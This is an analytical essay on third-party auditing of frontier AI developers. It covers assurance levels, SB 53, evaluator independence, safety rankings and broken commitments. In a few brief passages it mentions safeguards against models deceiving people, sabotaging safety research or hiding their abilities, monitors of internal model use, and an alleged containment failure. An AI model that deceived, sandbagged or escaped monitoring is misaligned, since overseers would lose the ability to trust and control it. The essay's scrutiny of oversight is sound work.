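*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a much more ambitious scheme. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access" to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how its executives make decisions. The scheme combines the four jobs that people now call auditing.

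The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of company-level risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
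- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

An auditor at AAL-1 might receive a table of test results and judge whether they support the company's claim. At AAL-2, the auditor might also rerun some of the tests, interview the staff who designed them and look for results missing from the table. METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving towards AAL-2, at least on the risks it covers. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because the scope of one is disputed.

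The levels make a statement such as "an independent auditor found the risk to be low" easier to interpret. They could also mislead if companies advertised a level without saying what the audit covered. For example, a thorough audit of how a company stores its weights would not reveal whether its models deceive their users. Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from more auditing. The proposal therefore needs criticism from people with no stake in the outcome, though this conflict of interest is not a reason to reject its argument.

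### How SB 53 could use audits

SB 53 supplies some of the evidence auditors would need. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain its "trust but verify" approach as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers may lock in poor rules if they act too early, but serious harm may happen first if they wait. Companies' disclosures under the law can later give lawmakers the evidence they lack now. New York and Illinois have since adopted or developed similar frameworks.

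Starting this way makes sense because a detailed standard written in 2025 would probably have missed much of what went wrong in 2026. But SB 53 does much more to require disclosure than verification. A large developer must describe the role of outside evaluators in its assessments, but it doesn't have to use any. Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone cannot justify trust, because companies have good reasons to keep many important details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. California could combine disclosure with verification by requiring an audit at a stated assurance level and a public summary of the result.

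### Who pays, who gives access and who can end the work

A company can influence an evaluator by paying it, by choosing what it sees and by ending the work. Refusing payment removes only the first influence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing, devices and office space. OpenAI still approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. The fuller assessment both intend for early 2027 also needs OpenAI's agreement.

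Transluce has some protection because it will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and it can take disagreements to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is more independent than OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so no outside body can settle a dispute.

Financial ties may matter more in Goodfire's case. Mowshowitz thinks the company's assignment looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence of independence.

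Access is probably the strongest of the three influences, because evaluators can find other funders but only OpenAI can let them examine its unreleased models. Evaluators know they may not be invited back if they publish a harsh report. OpenAI's dismissal of METR's contact there, whatever the reason, also showed how much evaluators depend on employees whom the company can remove.

Developers could make evaluators less dependent on any single company by paying into a common fund that hires them. Suppose five developers each contribute $10 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, whereas an evaluator with that developer as its only client would lose all of its income. However, the fund would not improve evaluators' access to the developers' models, and the developers might agree to keep it small unless a law set their contributions.

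A regulator could instead address all three influences by appointing the evaluator, requiring the company to give it access, and forbidding the company to end the work early. According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. That objection applies more strongly to running the tests than to choosing who runs them. A more serious worry is that a government that wants its companies to stay ahead might appoint lenient evaluators or stop appointing any.

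An industry standards body could act sooner, setting minimum terms for access, publication and ending an assessment so that evaluators would not have to negotiate them individually. But companies might write a standard they already meet. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published its own standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. Evaluators, however, have an incentive to ask for more access than they need, and no developer has to accept their terms.

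Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They model it on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Such waiting periods would strain a field with so few experts. One person who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

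Having a regulator appoint evaluators looks like the best long-term answer, because it is the only one of these remedies that takes control over access away from the company. Until a law provides for this, evaluators can at least insist on the right to disclose publicly which information or access a company refused them.

### Keeping pace with the models

Anthropic's August report covered its models up to a cutoff date. METR published its two reviews of the report 97 and 113 days after that date, by which time Anthropic had new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a four-month assessment like Apollo Research's could easily end after the company has released a newer model. An evaluator can work faster by doing less, as METR did in its short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, but the result is then closer to a second opinion than an audit.

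Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding that monitors cover every internal use of a company's models would lapse if staff connected a new tool without monitoring. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes daily.

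Auditors probably can't keep up with AI developers by testing every model in depth, and this will be harder when a company uses AI to speed up its research. They have a better chance of keeping up if they examine the parts of a company that change more slowly than its models. For example, a test of whether staff can stop a training run in time, or whether warnings reach the people who can act on them, should still be informative after the next release. Embedded evaluators can also monitor these things continuously, as long as the company keeps giving them access.

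## How far companies do what they promise

Embedded evaluators can examine a company's internal practices, but almost everyone else has to judge it by what it publishes. Several research groups have used that material to score and grade companies.

Rankings of AI developers try to assess how good a company's written policy is, how much the company discloses, and whether it did what it wrote. A developer might write an excellent policy and ignore it, or keep every promise and publish almost nothing. Most of the evidence behind the rankings consists of documents the companies wrote about themselves, so a high rank does not prove that a company keeps its word, though readers tend to take it that way.

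### The quality of the written frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the text of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management.

The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% on one it covers moderately and 100% on one it covers in an exemplary way, with four other possible scores in between. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. They then counted the four groups equally. Anthropic's framework scored 26% on identifying risks, 21% on analysing them, 41% on reducing them and 49% on governance, which averages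 to 34%.

That was the highest score, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati technology company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest on governance, where the median score was 20% and the combined best practice would have earned 75%. G42 had a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft named senior executives who own particular risks. Each company scored at least 75% for that one feature, but no company had all four. This is somewhat encouraging, because copying a committee or a reporting line is much easier than inventing a reliable test for a deceptive model.

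Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework's text contained roughly a third of what the researchers looked for, using weights they chose. It does not mean that Anthropic has dealt with a third of the danger or is twice as safe as a company that scored 17%. The researchers call their standard aspirational, and AI developers have had far less time to build up such practices than airlines or nuclear plants.

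The scoring also gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", so a company could raise its score by changing a few verbs without changing what its staff do. SB 53 gives large developers a reason to use weaker wording, because they can be caught breaking any firm promise in their framework. A framework can also score well for having capability thresholds even if they are much too high, because the researchers checked whether a process existed, not whether it was well designed.

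This helps explain why Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, although AI Lab Watch, which rates companies' safety work more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit written commitments. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. However, they published the reasoning behind all 780 scores for others to check.

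Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and Anthropic's current policy would probably score higher on that. However, Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers far more than frameworks. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded nine companies using 37 indicators across six areas. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. The experts graded the areas they knew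 and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their letter grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), where no company got more than a D+.

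In the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI received a C+ and Meta and xAI each received a D. Since then, OpenAI and xAI have fallen and Meta has risen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in summer 2025, gave Anthropic 2.64 and xAI 1.23. Anthropic's score has barely changed in the year since, while xAI's has fallen by almost half, to 0.65. Small changes mean little because the institute has since added indicators and a reviewer. xAI's fall is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and reviewers criticised the company for specific failings, including weak tests for dangerous abilities and reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of minors.

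The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Measuring only whether companies keep their promises can be misleading, because a company can improve its record by promising less.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel of worried experts will probably grade everyone harshly, so the ranking is more informative than the letter grades. A few indicators also reward companies for agreeing with a point of view. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and a company could reject that call for reasons that have little to do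 with how carefully it works.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said users can add the safety controls they need to these models, and that outside scrutiny of them is a check on a few powerful companies. This is a fair point about safeguards that only a model's host can apply. But most leading Chinese models also have open weights, and all three Chinese companies in the index scored higher than Mistral. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework.

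When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on the December edition of the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety and governance as its models advance. xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply that read "Legacy media lies." eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

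Grades can also become outdated quickly. The institute's reviewers complained that OpenAI's reassuring public messages did not match its position on legislation. In August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought the request might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

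### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined them by July 2024. The commitments included testing their models, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these promises.

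One study split the companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and initially disagreed on 117. The study attributes much of this disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to "advance privacy", which could mean many things.

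The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best on this, with evidence for two of the three security measures.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so a company that protects its weights without disclosing it gets the same score as one that does nothing. The companies had promised to secure their weights but not to explain how, and a detailed explanation could help a thief. OpenAI got no credit for an insider-threat programme, although it now lists one among its defences. It may have set up the programme since the scoring, or it may have had one all along without disclosing it.

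At least one company had publicly documented each of the three security measures, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments to explain what they did about each one. If signatories to the White House accord of September 2026 publish no evidence, outsiders will also struggle to tell whether they met their deadlines.

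The method can also make companies look better than they are. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, but eight of them did not make models that produce either.

Openness can count against a company. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only developer to explain how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model. It disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers criticised the timing. Its rivals may have done the same or worse, but they had not given the reviewers a comparable statement.

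| Company | Written framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Evidence of keeping White House commitments, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 67% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
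| xAI | 16% | F | Did not sign |
| Z.ai | None published | D- | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | None published | D- | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | None published | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | None published | F | Did not sign |

The three studies rank the companies similarly, but their agreement is weaker evidence for that ranking than it looks, because all three depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. This gives an advantage in every study to companies that write a lot about safety.

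### Missing documents

A broken promise is easiest to establish when the company promised to publish something. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had not published the safety frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit: Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), 01.AI, Minimax, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company may have given a framework to European regulators in confidence, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

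Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by publishing nothing. The institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety work. But they credited Z.ai with some preparation for incidents, and Alibaba with being more open than its Chinese peers about how its models tend to misbehave.

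xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework promised to share such results. The framework was still a draft at that point. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which came out in August. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why. Whatever the reason, removing a threshold just after a model has passed it defeats the purpose of setting one in advance.

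Google released Gemini 2.5 in early 2025 without publishing safety information. It described the release as experimental and published a model card some weeks later. Millions of people can use an experimental model, so the label does little to justify the delay.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53 and of companies' own rules

SB 53 made some of these promises enforceable in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not following its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

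In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed those safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also said that its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that the model lacked such autonomy.

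Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

OpenAI may have meant the rule this way from the start, but it explained the rule too late. Developers can change their frameworks under SB 53, so OpenAI could have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Instead, it explained the rule in the same report that announced the model, so outsiders could not tell whether it had followed the rule or adjusted it to fit the release.

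A breach of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can pursue it, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI now complies with SB 53 through a framework other than its Preparedness Framework. A similar dispute today might therefore depend on whether OpenAI had misled people about the Preparedness Framework, which would be harder to prove.

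The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its security could not contain its models. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. OpenAI objects to being singled out, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

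If the case goes ahead, it could produce much better evidence than any index, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal rules, messages and logs, and compare what staff did with what the rules required. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

The institute's reviewers also judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. They were most critical of Meta because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, though they considered its written policy reasonable. Employees deciding whether to report a problem will probably pay more attention to how the company treated the last person who did than to its policy.

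### Shortfalls that Anthropic reported itself

In October 2024, Anthropic published a short list of ways it had failed to follow its own policy during the policy's first year. Staff had completed one set of evaluations three days late. The policy had not made clear how to record changes to certain tests, and in some tests staff might have got slightly better performance from the model by using standard techniques. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk.

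The weak testing mattered more than the late evaluations, which attracted attention because they were easy to understand. A test that does not bring out a model's full ability may give the wrong answer, which is worse than getting the right answer three days late. The errors were small, and the company seems to have been right that they did little harm. In 2026 it disclosed a far more serious lapse, involving contractors' chats.

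A company may admit to more lapses only because it looked harder and published more of what it found. The same is true of incident counts.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, as GovAI notes. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic presents them as "public goals" rather than commitments. Anthropic sets the goals, can change them and decides whether it has met them.

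Anthropic (2026) last updated its log of changes on 19 October, and the next target date is 15 December.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Study how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, and estimate the costs | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
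| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour systematically against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Find weaknesses in weapons classifiers at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October |
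| Publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Investigate cyberattacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a wide range of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

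Anthropic does not describe any of its goals as missed. The goal that came closest to being missed concerns Claude's Constitution, a document that sets out how the company wants its model to behave. Anthropic kept the public version up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. But it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Stopping the checks was reasonable, but Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date with part of it unfinished. An outside grader would probably have called it a partial miss.

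Anthropic had already loosened one part of this goal in July, in a change it calls a clarification. It originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. It now plans to do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the changed text. If staff changed the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the public update would be due by 30 August instead of 1 April.

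The delay to the secure research environment is easier to defend. In May, Anthropic postponed the target date by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements, and it explained the choice publicly. By October it had gone beyond the planned study and built prototype environments, though it had not put much work into the physical security in the original idea. In May its staff had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but in October Anthropic planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

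Some goals in Anthropic's roadmap are almost impossible to miss. Anthropic will meet its goal for a policy framework on the pace of AI if it either publishes a proposal or explains why it decided not to. It also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version of the roadmap is redacted, so outsiders may not be able to check the result, although all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full text.

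The roadmap has become more important since November, when Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for AI research. According to GovAI, the company commits to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals at this threshold. Some of Anthropic's obligations for its most advanced models therefore depend on a list it can rewrite. Anthropic could ask the outside reviewer who checks its procedures each year to also grade the roadmap against the original wording of each goal.
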